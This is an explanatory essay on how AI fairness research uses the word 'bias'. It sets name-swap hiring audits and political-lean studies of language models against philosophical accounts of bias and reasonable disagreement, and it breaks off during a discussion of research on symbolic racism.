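# Bias or disagreement? Why the difference matters when AI systems are judged for political bias

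## What does "bias" mean in research on AI fairness?

Researchers in AI fairness study whether automated systems treat people justly, and they usually call it "bias" when a system does not. They apply the word to programs that screen job applicants, score loans or recognise faces. They also apply it to language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, where it has come to cover political opinions as well.

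The first comes from hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen language models pairs of candidate profiles for some 6,000 real US job postings. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for the White-coded names. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of the Black-coded names. Gao and colleagues count a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) summarises other name-swap audits, whose results are mixed. Several found racial or gender gaps, while one that swapped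 names in Indian interview transcripts found no significant effect.

In the second case, someone asks a model whether abortion should be legal, and the model answers that it should. Not every system will answer this way. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six current systems, varying the political views that the user revealed beforehand. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT shifted its answer towards the user's views, and Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never answered anyone else, while xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. If a user who believes abortion is wrong does get the answer "legal", she may well call the model biased, and many researchers would use the same word.

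What do the two cases have in common? Each has a lean in one direction and somebody who objects to it. Beyond that they look rather different. In the hiring case there are two applicants, and one of them does worse because of something that has no bearing on the job. In the abortion case the model compares nobody with anybody. The user's complaint is that it has got the question wrong, or that it had no business answering. (If the model had answered her and refused a user of the opposite view, there would again be two people to compare, and Timoneda likens that sort of behaviour to discrimination by employers.)

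### How a language model comes to its answers

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far, and writes by repeatedly choosing a likely word and adding it to the text. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) gives the probability of a passage w of T words as p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1}), where each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. The first stage of training, pre-training, adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model until it assigns high probability to passages from a huge collection of human writing. The model therefore mirrors that collection, including whatever the writers tended to associate with women, Muslims or trade unions.

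A model that has only been pre-trained may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", as Timoneda explains. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on questions paired with good answers, a step known as instruction-tuning, and then on human ratings. People rank several answers to the same prompt from best to worst, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the second model. Developers may also add standing instructions and filters. Whoever writes the rules for the raters must decide which political questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion.

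Researchers disagree about which stage does most to shape a model's politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that training texts skew left and that their stances correlate strongly with the models' stances, in most cases before any later training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) gives evidence that later training matters more for preferences between countries. In six of seven developers' models, it moved the answers towards the developer's own country or region. Left–right opinions and preferences between countries may just arise at different stages. A penalty on certain names can also enter at any of these stages, so knowing where a skew began is not enough to determine what kind of skew it is.

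### Four things the word can mean

"Bias" originally meant a slant. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) traces the word from Old French to the game of bowls, where it referred to the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve. Statisticians later gave it an exact meaning. If θ is the true value of some quantity and θ̂ is an estimate of it, the bias of the estimate is E[θ̂] − θ, the difference between the average estimate and the true value. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) gives the example of four field workers who collect ecological data, one of whom records inflated values. The overall average is too high, and sending the same four people out again will not correct it. Statistical bias of this kind can exist only where there is a true value, and it need not wrong anyone.

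Social bias is unfair stereotyping or treatment of people because of a group they belong to or seem to belong to. The definition covers both how a system depicts a group and what people get. Weidinger and colleagues cite a test of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, in which the model matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23 percent of cases. This depiction is harmful even when no decision about a person is involved. They also describe unequal treatment by Amazon's experimental recruitment model, which had learned from the company's past hiring and ranked a CV lower if it contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Sex is a protected attribute, a feature on which such a decision ought not to depend, and the name of a chess club is a proxy attribute, a seemingly neutral feature that carries information about a protected one. The developers corrected the model's handling of such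 terms, but it still disadvantaged women because past hiring had disadvantaged them, and the company abandoned the project. Stereotyping and unequal treatment often occur together, but a screening program can mark women down without producing any text about them.

The idea of implicit bias comes from psychology. Kinjal Dave, writing for the research institute Data & Society, begins its history with Walter Lippmann, whose *Public Opinion* (1922) popularised the word "stereotype" for a distorted picture of a group that people absorb from their culture. Social psychologists later began to use "bias" for something implicit and inevitable in how the mind sorts the world. Their best-known test, the Implicit Association Test of 1998, measures how quickly people pair, for instance, Black and White faces with pleasant and unpleasant words. The timings may reveal an association that the person taking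 the test would sincerely reject.

Computer scientists borrowed the design, replacing reaction time with the distance between words in a model's internal representation. They found that names common among African Americans lay closer to unpleasant words than names common among European Americans did. It is doubtful that a model can disown anything the way a person can, but something like the psychologists' pattern does appear. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) presents evidence that models show little prejudice when a prompt mentions race directly, but a good deal when African American English signals it indirectly. Further training on human preferences reduced explicit prejudice but not implicit prejudice.

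Bias can also mean political lean, which is the position of a model's answers on a political scale, whether or not the model treats anyone unfairly. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, compared the results with the votes of real parties, and placed most models at the centre-left. The position depends on the test. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) found that models that lean left on a questionnaire vote like centrists on actual Swiss referenda. Concluding that a model is at fault because it stands left of centre requires a further premise about where it ought to stand.

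### How the senses ran together

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They found the papers' motives vague and often inconsistent. Sixteen percent gave only a vague reason for the work or none, and 32 percent had no apparent ethical concern behind them. "Racial bias" alone could mean that a model placed Black names near unpleasant words, that a program scored the emotional tone of a sentence differently when the name in it changed, or that a filter rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The papers also did not clearly separate stereotyping from unequal treatment. Thirty gave the unfair distribution of things like jobs and credit among their reasons, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers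 usually found a stereotype inside a model and speculated about its effect on a future application such as a CV filter. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

Few took up the request. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers from ten years of leading conferences, some published before the 2020 survey by Blodgett and colleagues and some after. They found that 155 never defined "bias", including 94 published after the survey. Blodgett and colleagues had included only papers on social bias and excluded those that used the keyword in other senses, such as media bias. Ghosh and Wilson included work on any slant or opinion in a model's output, and gave political bias as an example.

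On their view, to be biased "is to simply lean towards or have a particular opinion", which is sometimes harmless or even good. A program that offers flu vaccine to the elderly first has an age bias, and nobody should want to remove it. They therefore think attention should go to harm. This is a sensible correction to the habit of treating every measured skew as a defect, but it puts the penalty on a name and the view on abortion in the same category, with only harm to distinguish them. That test hardly works for abortion, because people who disagree about whether it should be legal will also disagree about whether a model does harm by answering that it should.

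Weidinger and colleagues draw a firmer distinction between two meanings of bias in an appendix on definitions. In classical statistics, they note, bias is the difference between a model's prediction and the truth. In "sociotechnical" research, which studies technology together with the society around it, bias is a skew that leads to unjust discrimination based on traits such as age, gender or religion. A model that predicts exactly whom a sexist employer will hire has no statistical bias but a lot of sociotechnical bias. The word "discrimination" also has two meanings, because in machine learning it traditionally means only telling categories apart.

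Political lean does not fit either definition well. There is no agreed true value for whether abortion should be legal, so nobody can compute the error, and the bare answer "yes" does not treat one person worse than another because of a trait. Some political answers surely do insult a group, such as religious believers, but then the complaint is about the insult, and the evidence for it has to come from how the model speaks of believers, not from its position on a political scale.

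In *It is not About Bias but Discrimination*, Yun, Wagner and Heilinger (2024) trace the confusion to the standard researchers use to measure bias. Every finding of bias reports a gap between what a model produces and what an unbiased model would produce, and that standard may be descriptive (how things are) or normative (how they should be). Suppose nine in ten nurses are women. A model that refers to a nurse as "she" nine times in ten is unbiased by the descriptive standard but heavily biased by a normative standard of equal representation. A model that uses "she" and "he" equally often is heavily biased by the descriptive standard but meets the normative one.

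Yun and colleagues separate accuracy from fairness using four scenarios from the philosophers Deery and Bailey. In Utopia Land, a model is both accurate and morally right, and in Disaster Land it is neither. Most published measures of bias assume one of the other two: Fantasy Land, where the model is fair but inaccurate, or Dilemma Land, where it is accurate but reproduces an unfair world. Studies that check a model against national labour statistics assume Dilemma Land. Yun and colleagues argue that taking the status quo as the target is a normative decision, though such studies may look neutral, and so is choosing whose statistics to use. They propose objecting to bias when, and because, it amounts to wrongful discrimination.

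Their analysis applies especially strongly to political lean, although their examples are mostly about gender. A descriptive standard would presumably require the model to match public opinion, but public opinion differs between countries. A normative standard would require it to give the right answer, no answer, or both sides at equal length. People who disagree about abortion are likely to disagree about which of these the model should do, too.

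### Does recent work still group them?

Research on AI fairness mostly uses the word "bias" for political slant as well as for prejudice about race or gender. Gao and colleagues describe a literature on bias "across dimensions including race, gender, religion, and political orientation". *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) uses "social biases" for the slant of news summaries, votes on United Nations resolutions and affinities with men's or women's values. Chen and colleagues write that political biases "may be more socially accepted yet equally harmful" compared with stereotypes of race and gender, but they offer no common measure of harm for checking whether the harms are equal.

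There are exceptions. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists race, gender, age, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation in its definition of explicit discrimination, but not politics. Its general definition of bias still combines disparities, stereotypes and inaccuracies. *IndoBias* (2026), a test for Indonesian languages, lists political affiliation with ethnicity and gender, but its items concern stereotypes, and a stereotype about a party's supporters is social bias in the ordinary sense. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) report that models predicted votes in the European Parliament less accurately for the far left and far right than for centrist groups. They call this political bias, though it is closer to a difference in error rates. So even "political bias" may now refer to an opinion,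 a mistake or a prejudice.

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) uses the word "bias" more broadly still. The study had five models play a professor who can share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people, one from a richer region and one from the Global South. Three large commercial models favoured the Global South. Their preference largely followed national income, and it was weak or absent when the two countries were equally rich. AlDahoul and colleagues call this a "pro-equity bias". It could equally be called a view about fairness, that scarce help should go where the need is greater, and one can argue for or against that view. One could object, for example, to judging researchers by their group, since a country's income is a poor guide to what a particular researcher can afford. The two small models favoured the richer region whatever the incomes,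 which is also reported as bias, though it is much harder to see what principle that preference would express.

Dave complains that "bias" is too mild a word for racism and sexism, since it makes an institutional wrong sound like a quirk of perception. The abortion case suggests the reverse complaint, that the word is too strong for an opinion someone rejects. Scholars often use ambiguous words, but the ambiguity may matter more here because calling something bias implies that researchers should find and reduce it. That goal is clear enough for a penalty on a name, because the name should make no difference. It is less clear what reducing bias would mean for a judgement about abortion, or about who most deserves help. What is lost if researchers call all of these bias?

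## What separates a biased judgement from one that others merely reject?

That depends on whether the penalty on a name and the view on abortion differ in kind, or only in how strongly people object to them. To answer that, we need an account of what makes a judgement biased. The Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly gives one in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). On his norm-theoretic account, bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness.

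A norm here is a standard that a judgement ought to meet, whether moral (treat people with respect), epistemic (believe what the evidence supports) or practical. Kelly requires a genuine norm because breaking a merely customary rule is not in itself bias. A shopkeeper who ignored the etiquette of a segregated town was not biased for doing so. Kelly also requires the departure to be systematic, because anyone can make an occasional mistake. Public Discourse, an online journal that reviewed the book in 2023, gives the example of a criminal court, which is supposed to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A court may sometimes convict an innocent person because the evidence was faulty, and this need not involve bias. But a judge who thinks that defendants of a certain race are probably guilty will repeatedly err in the same direction.

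Many biases are also failures of symmetry, or failures to treat like cases alike. The hard part is deciding which similarities matter. A university that prefers strong applicants to weak ones treats people differently, and few object. But if it prefers one of two equally strong applicants because of her race, it breaks a symmetry that matters. Kelly does not think we must always treat like cases alike. In an old philosophical puzzle, a donkey standing midway between two identical bales of hay would starve if it insisted on treating them alike. Symmetry also doesn't guarantee decent treatment. One of Vince Lombardi's players said that the football coach treated all of them like dogs.

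The name penalty in hiring fits this account easily, since it breaks a symmetry that matters, repeatedly and in the same direction. The abortion answer is harder to classify because it is unclear which norm, if any, the model has departed from. The user who objects may reply that it has departed from the truth, and on her view it has, but she and her opponents disagree about precisely that.

### Why each side finds the other biased

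Kelly's account predicts this sort of stand-off. He argues that attributions of bias are perspectival, meaning that whom we think biased on a topic depends on what we think about the topic itself. Public Discourse illustrates this with his example of a devout student who believes that his religion is true but declines to say that followers of other religions are mistaken. The student's position is unstable, because if his doctrines are true, then doctrines that contradict them are false. Political views work the same way. If two people hold opposed views, each will see the other as departing from the correct standard, even if they are equally informed and rational and have the same evidence. Kelly also holds that in many disagreements, rationality requires us to see the other side as biased even if we know nothing about how they reached their view.

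The reviewer, who opposes abortion, recalls a colleague who wondered how he could cover the subject fairly in class. He asked whether she would worry just as much about a professor who supported abortion rights. "But that's different," she said. Opponents of abortion can surely make the same mistake. Psychologists call the tendency to find less bias in oneself than in others the bias blind spot. Johnson (2024) points out in *Varieties of Bias* that Kelly's account explains it rather well. People judge both their own beliefs and everyone else's by the norms they themselves accept, and their own beliefs usually pass.

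Accusations of political bias are therefore weak evidence of it. When a user reports that a model is biased about abortion, we learn that she disagrees with the model, and perhaps not much more. Kelly opens his book, excerpted in Princeton Alumni Weekly, by observing that critics on the left blame racial bias in the justice system while conservatives blame political bias in the media and the universities. The two camps agree about little else, but both think bias is a large part of the problem.

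It might seem to follow that nobody ever merely disagrees, and that every dispute is a dispute about who is biased. This would be too quick. On Kelly's account a judgement either departs from a genuine norm or it doesn't, whatever the parties think. And the parties often share the norm that matters. An employer who has marked down Black-coded names will usually agree that names should not count, so the gap convicts him by his own standard. Someone who thinks that abortion should be legal probably accepts no standard by which that view is a departure. (A convinced racist rejects the norm about names, too, and is biased all the same. His rejecting it only affects what we can prove to his satisfaction.)

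### Systematic errors that are not biases

Some systematic departures from a norm are ones that nobody would call bias. Kelly himself mentions someone who makes the same mistake in every long division, and Johnson mentions a speaker who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". A basketball referee is a better test, because people do accuse referees of bias. When a defender moves into the path of the player with the ball, the foul is on the defender under the rules. Suppose a referee always calls it on the player with the ball instead, and does so equally often for both teams. He departs from the rules systematically, but most people would call him incompetent rather than biased.

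Kelly replies that he is offering an explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a messy everyday concept with a cleaner one that may differ from it at the margins. That may resolve the case of mispronounced names, but applying the word "bias" to referees is not a marginal use.

One could also argue that the referee is biased after all, in favour of defenders. This is partly right, but it depends on there being two sides, one of which does worse for no good reason. Bad long division has no sides, so bias seems to require somebody or something that the error favours. This requirement is helpful when the judgement concerns people, but less so when it concerns a policy, because answering a yes-or-no question always favours one answer over the other, and that can't be enough to make the judgement biased.

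Kelly counts accuracy among the norms that a biased belief may depart from. But people long ago followed the evidence they had and wrongly concluded that the sun goes round the earth, and it would be strange to call them biased. The natural fix is to say that the norm for belief is to follow the evidence, in the hope of reaching the truth. Kelly would resist this, because in his talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias* he defends the claim that a person can be biased because of her social environment, even if her own thinking works impeccably.

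If truth is the norm, anyone who is consistently on the wrong side of a political question is biased, however well she reasoned, whereas if the norm is to follow the evidence, she may be wrong without being biased. The evidence norm seems better here, because otherwise a critic would have to settle whether abortion should be legal before she could say whether a model was biased about it. Kelly's view does have some appeal when the judge is a machine, because Amazon's recruitment model had, in a sense, followed its evidence, and most people would still call it biased. But the moral norm about how to treat applicants can explain that case without a norm of truth.

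Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias", which criticises, from a non-pejorative sense, as when a coin is biased towards heads, and he uses the distinction to defend his account against counterexamples. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) also argues that this defence fails, and he suspects that "bias" has no non-pejorative sense at all. In his reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly denies that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. Kelly may well be right about coins, but most people who read that a chatbot has a political bias will take it as a criticism. This is a difficulty for Ghosh and Wilson's proposal that to be biased is simply to lean.

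Johnson herself defends a rival account, on which bias has a function. Evidence nearly always leaves several conclusions open, and a bias is whatever guides a system to one of them. For example, people see flat shaded circles as bumps and hollows because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. Learning programs also need assumptions of this kind to generalize from old examples to new ones. Kelly objects that in many standard cases of bias, the evidence does not leave several conclusions open. Even if Johnson's account fits those cases, finding such a bias in a model would not show that the model is at fault. Johnson accepts that a neutral account of bias needs a further theory to tell good biases from bad ones, and she looks to norms for help with it. So her account also raises the questions of which norms are genuine and what to do when people disagree about them.

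### When a disagreement is reasonable

Some disagreements do not suggest that anyone has gone wrong. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a philosophy paper about algorithms, defines these exactly. Two people reasonably disagree about a claim if and only if (a) the disagreement is epistemically rational, (b) it would persist even if both reasoned flawlessly, (c) their evidence is on a par, and (d) both are adequately morally motivated. The paper uses this definition to argue for limits on when anyone may demand that others correct an algorithm, but the definition helps distinguish bias from disagreement even if one rejects that argument.

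Muralidharan and Schaefer (2023), in *Institutional Review Boards and Public Justification*, give reasons for conditions like these. The condition on evidence goes back to John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a bridge that he does not know is unsafe. A bystander who does know may disagree with him about whether he should cross, but only because the man lacks a crucial fact. The condition on motivation excludes people who do not care about doing right, since a sociopath may reject a law without making any error of reasoning. It does not require people to hold the correct moral views, because then all reasonable people would agree about morality by definition.

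*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* counts two people's evidence as on a par when adding the other's evidence would change what it is rational for each person to believe. Read literally, this implies that if two people have exactly the same evidence, their evidence is not on a par, because adding the other's would change nothing. Muralidharan and Schaefer avoid the problem by requiring only that neither person's evidence be inferior. One person's evidence is inferior if the other has all of it plus something crucial, or if only the other's evidence is decisive.

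*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that people can reasonably disagree about whether to keep the Sabbath or refrain from abortion, but not about teaching evolution or about certain vaccine mandates. In defending mandates, it argues that nobody can reasonably value personal freedom enough to permit drunk driving, so nobody can reasonably value it enough to permit something much riskier. It then compares the death rate from COVID-19 in the United States, about 1 percent of cases, with a rate of 0.02 percent for the harm that drunk drivers do to others. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is the chance that an infected person dies and the second concerns the chance that a driver kills somebody else. A critic of mandates could therefore accept the principle but reject the comparison. People will sometimes disagree about whether a disagreement is reasonable,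 but that hardly shows that no disagreements are reasonable.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American political philosopher John Rawls gave the standard explanation of why well-informed people who reason flawlessly would still disagree. He thought that a variety of reasonable but incompatible worldviews is "the normal result of the exercise of human reason" in a free society, and he explained it by what he called the burdens of judgment. The evidence on a question may be complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter may still weigh them differently. Moral and political concepts are vague, so hard cases need interpretation. People assess evidence and values in light of their whole life experience, which differs from person to person. There are often strong considerations of different kinds on both sides, and no set of institutions has room for every value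 people might want it to serve.

The entry *Burdens of judgment* (2015) in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* adds that Rawls wanted these burdens to motivate restraint as well as explain disagreement. Someone who accepts them should hesitate to use state power on behalf of a worldview that others reasonably reject. Rawls was thinking mainly of religions and philosophies of life. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, a critique of Rawls, argues that the same causes also produce reasonable disagreement about all but a few highly abstract political questions. This seems right, since housing policy involves conflicting evidence and competing values at least as much as theology does.

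Whether Rawls and Kelly conflict here depends again on the norm from which bias departs. Rawls's burdens of judgment give us reason to see our opponents as reasonable, while Kelly's perspectival point implies that we will see them as biased. If the norm is truth, a person who believes something about rent control must think that her steadfast opponents are biased, but if it is good reasoning or fair treatment, she can think they are wrong without thinking they are biased.

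Disagreements about evidence and disagreements about values also call for different responses. If two people disagree about how much rent control discourages building, they have an epistemic disagreement, about what the evidence supports, and better studies might narrow it. They may instead agree on how many fewer homes would be built but disagree about whether keeping tenants in their homes is worth that loss. No study of the housing market will settle this. Both can be principled disagreements, in which people weigh relevant evidence or values differently and their judgements don't depend on who is involved. The two kinds often occur together, as when someone who cares a lot about tenants is also unconvinced by studies that find rent control reduces building.

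### Four graders and one submission

Suppose a city invites proposals on rent control and has graders rate each one from 0 to 10 on how well it protects tenants and how well it protects the supply of housing. Each grader then takes a weighted average of the two ratings. One proposal earns 8 for protecting tenants and 3 for protecting the housing supply.

Grader A weights tenant security at 0.7 and supply at 0.3, and grader B does the reverse. Grader C uses A's weights but takes off a point because of the author's surname. Grader D also uses A's weights and takes off nothing, but reads the passage on tenant security less generously, giving it 6 instead of 8, when the author seems to belong to a group that D dislikes.

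| Grader | Calculation | Score | Gap from A | Score under a surname the grader has nothing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 | 6.5 | none | 6.5 |
| B | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| C | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 − 1 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| D | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 6.5 |

B's score differs most from A's, yet B is the only one of the other three judges whom the example does not show to be biased. C and D both treat the author unfairly, but their scores are closer to A's. So we cannot tell from the size of the gap between two judges' scores whether it comes from bias or disagreement. An auditor who took A as the standard and looked for the largest deviation would correct B and might well leave C alone.

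The gaps between scores are more informative over many submissions. If a proposal earns s for security and h for supply, A's score exceeds B's by 0.4 × (s − h). A proposal that earns 8 for security and 3 for supply gets 6.5 from A and 4.5 from B, and one that earns 3 and 8 gets 4.5 from A and 6.5 from B. If the city receives equal numbers of each, A and B will have the same average, though they differ by two points on every submission. Their disagreement depends on the content of the proposals, whereas C takes off a point based on the surname, whatever the proposal contains.

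We also can't rank prejudices by the size of a gap, because the same prejudice can do more than twice as much damage in one judge's score as in another's. D's misreading takes two points off the rating for tenant security, which lowers the author's score by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points. If B misread the passage in the same way, the author would lose only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points, because B cares less about tenant security.

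D is also harder to catch than C, because there is no deduction to find in the calculation. Suppose another grader uses A's weights but has read different research on construction and honestly rates the proposal 6 for supply, which gives a total of 7.4. Her score sheet looks much like D's, since both graders kept A's weights and changed a rating. But she changed the rating because of evidence about housing, while D did so because of the author's apparent group.

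### Three tests, and where they fail

The most direct way to look for such a cause is to give each grader the same submission under a different surname. A and B give the same scores as before, while C gives 1 point more and D gives 1.4 more. This swap test compares a grader only with himself, so his weights are the same in both scores and the result does not depend on whether anyone else approves of them. This is a great advantage on political questions. *Poli-Bias* (2026) applies the test to language models by swapping the countries in questions about international conflicts, with fictional countries and countries that have no recent conflict as controls. It also separates unequal treatment from refusals and from general inconsistency, which is necessary because a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. In their work on parliamentary votes, Chen and colleagues likewise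 assess a model's ideological position separately from its bias towards particular political entities.

The swap test can miss a bias that works through a proxy attribute. Johnson imagines a woman, Mary, applying to study mathematics at several universities. One evaluator, Dr. R, looks only at standardised test scores and deliberately avoids information about gender. Changing Mary's name would make no difference, since Dr. R never sees it. But if women score lower because they have had less access to preparation, Johnson argues, one could still say Dr. R's method amounts to gender bias. Others will say Dr. R is merely strict, and the swap test can't settle the disagreement because its result is the same either way.

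The swap test can also wrongly indicate bias, because sometimes a person's identity ought to matter. Public Discourse describes a mother who sees her own child and a stranger's child drowning, and who saves the stranger's because he has better prospects. Most people would be appalled. Few would think less of a mother who saved her own child, even though she would fail a swap test, but they would judge a lifeguard who owed both children equal care differently. The test therefore works only where people agree that the swapped feature is irrelevant. They agree that surnames are irrelevant on a housing submission, but political parties are more difficult, since a party's name may carry information about its record.

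Another approach is to ask the judge for a reason and check whether he applies it to all cases. B can say that in this city a shortage of homes does more harm than insecure tenancies, and an auditor can check whether he weights supply just as heavily in every other submission. D will have trouble explaining why the same paragraph is worth 8 from one author and 6 from another. So would Ms. O, another of Mary's evaluators, if she had to explain her judgement. She sincerely believes in equality but finds that Mary just seems less suitable, for reasons she never spells out and that would not hold up under questioning. The argument about vaccines and drunk driving is a similar test of whether someone would accept the weight he gives to freedom in one case when it is applied to another.

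Prejudice can be consistent, however. Mary's most traditional evaluator, Mr. T, has written a series of books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking, and he applies this general reason to every woman. To fault him, one has to examine whether the evidence supports his reason and whether even a true average would justify ignoring Mary's own record. Honest judges may also fail to give a reason, because much of what guides skilled judgement is not available to introspection. People assume that light comes from above, for example, but nobody discovered this by introspection. And a fluent speaker, including a language model, can produce a general principle after the fact for nearly any verdict, so a good reason from a model deserves no more trust than its scores justify.

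We can also show a judge what influenced his judgement and ask whether he stands by it. If C learns that he took a point off because of the author's surname, he may be embarrassed and restore it. If B learns that his weights lowered the author's score by two points, he will probably say that he intended that. This endorsement test captures the fact that people do not want to be cured of principled disagreement. It requires evidence about the cause, such as the result of a swap test, because a judge's own impression is weak evidence. Kelly argues that introspection is bound to be an unreliable way of detecting one's own bias. Johnson compares the situation to that of a chess player who knows why she made each move and is surprised to hear that she always brings her queen out early.

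The endorsement test also fails for Mr. T, who would be glad to learn that Mary's sex had influenced him. His endorsement does not make that influence legitimate. With a computer program, it is unclear whom to ask. Johnson's last evaluator, MatGPT, is a program that learned from the records of past students who went on to successful careers, most of whom were men, and it has no opinion about what it learned. A language model can be asked, but models often deny a prejudice that they still show in indirect tests. It may be more useful to ask the developer, who can at least change the model if they do not endorse what influenced it.

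All three tests have trouble detecting a pretext. Suppose that B has no real view about housing but dislikes a group whose members mostly rent, and whose submissions usually earn 8 for security and 3 for supply. By giving supply a weight of 0.7, he holds them to 4.5, where A would have given them 6.5. He never looks at a surname, so he passes the swap test. His rule covers every submission, and there is a respectable case for it. If an auditor asks whether he endorses the weights, he will say yes, and if she asks about the dislike, he will lie. His scores on these submissions are the same as an honest B's, so to tell the two apart the auditor has to change who benefits from the rule. Suppose that members of the group start sending in proposals that earn 3 for security and 8 for supply. An honest B will apply the same weights and give them 6.5, but a B who is acting on dislike may start giving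 security more weight.

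## How have researchers separated prejudice from principle in people?

Since the 1980s, American political scientists have argued about whether white opposition to affirmative action comes from principle or prejudice. Most white Americans say they believe in racial equality, yet a majority of them oppose affirmative action for Black Americans. Some may object on principle, because they think employers should ignore race or that government should do less for everyone. Others may dislike the people who would benefit. Both groups tell pollsters they oppose the policy, so pollsters can't tell them apart from that answer alone.

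### The dispute over symbolic racism

By the 1970s few white Americans would tell an interviewer that Black people were inferior. In *Prejudice and Politics* (1981), Donald Kinder and David Sears argued that prejudice had changed into what they called symbolic racism, a blend of hostility towards Black people and a sense that they violate traditional values such as hard work. Their evidence came from a survey of white voters in Los Angeles, where Tom Bradley, who was Black, had run for mayor against Sam Yorty, who was white. Its questions included whether Black people were too pushy, whether the government gave them preferential treatment, and whether they really needed the welfare money they received. Answers to such questions predicted support for Yorty, while fear of Black violence in the neighbourhood or reluctance to have Black neighbours added little to the prediction.

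Kinder and Lynn Sanders later developed a closely related scale, which they called racial resentment. Its short version has four statements. People score as more resentful if they agree that Black people should work their way up without special favours, as Irish, Italian and Jewish Americans did, or that Black people would be as well off as whites if they tried harder. They also score as more resentful if they disagree that Black people have got less than they deserve, or that slavery and discrimination have made it hard for Black people to leave the lower class.

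Sniderman and Tetlock (1986), in *Symbolic Racism*, objected that such questions attribute a motive without evidence of it. Someone who wants a small government, or who thinks that anyone can get ahead by hard work, more or less has to give the "resentful" answers. Those answers predict opposition to government programmes, but the same political outlook may produce both. Some of the questions also come close to asking about the policy itself. If a survey asks whether Black people on welfare could manage without it, researchers learn very little from finding that the answers predict views on welfare. Enders (2019), in *A Matter of Principle?*, summarises the critics' claim that prejudiced and conservative answers are "observationally equivalent".

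Kinder and Sanders replied that prejudice now takes "the language of American individualism". This may well be true of many people. But Feldman and Huddy (2005), in *Racial Resentment and White Opposition to Race-Conscious Programs*, point out that this view leaves no room for an individualist who is not a racist. If praising hard work counts as a sign of prejudice, everyone who praises it will be classed as prejudiced.

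Other defenders tried to remove the overlap. P. J. Henry and Sears cut references to government help from the four statements, and the scale still strongly predicted white opposition to racial policies. Roos, Hughes and Reichelmann (2019), in *A Puzzle of Racial Attitudes*, also dispute that the items merely measure views on policy. Rabinowitz, Sears and colleagues (2009), in *Why Do White Americans Oppose Race-Targeted Policies?*, analysed national survey answers from 569 white respondents in 1990 and 708 in 2000. Among people who were similarly conservative and wanted similar amounts of government, those with higher symbolic racism scores were still more likely to oppose policies to help Black Americans. The scores predicted views on programmes such as food stamps less well.

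Comparisons of this kind depend on measuring principle accurately. Suppose a survey measures individualism with three crude questions. Two people may get the same score even though one is a much stronger individualist, and she will probably also agree more strongly that Black people should work their way up. Researchers will then count part of her individualism as racism. Feldman and Huddy make this criticism of an earlier study by Kinder and Tali Mendelberg, whose measure of individualism had low reliability, meaning that people's answers to its questions were not strongly correlated with each other.

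Rabinowitz and colleagues also ran an experiment with college students, varying whether a policy helped Black people or women. Scores on the symbolic racism scale predicted opposition only when the policy helped Black people. This is good evidence that the scale measures more than dislike of big government, but weaker evidence that it measures prejudice. A student might believe, after reading some economics, perhaps bad, that discrimination still holds women back but no longer holds Black Americans back. She would score high on the scale and oppose only the policy for Black people, but her disagreement with the researchers would be epistemic.

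### Changing who benefits

In a different experiment, Feldman and Huddy interviewed 760 white residents of New York State by telephone in 2000 and 2001. They asked how far respondents favoured special college scholarships for students in the top 15 percent of their school class, even if the school's grades were not in the top 15 percent nationally. Each respondent heard one of eight randomly chosen versions of the question, which differed only in how they described the students. If racial resentment is prejudice, it should predict opposition to scholarships for Black students but not for white ones, whereas if it is principle, it should predict opposition to both.

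| Students described as | White | Black | No race mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 83.8% in favour | 64.0% | just over 80% |
| Middle-class | 63.7% | 44.7% | 75% |
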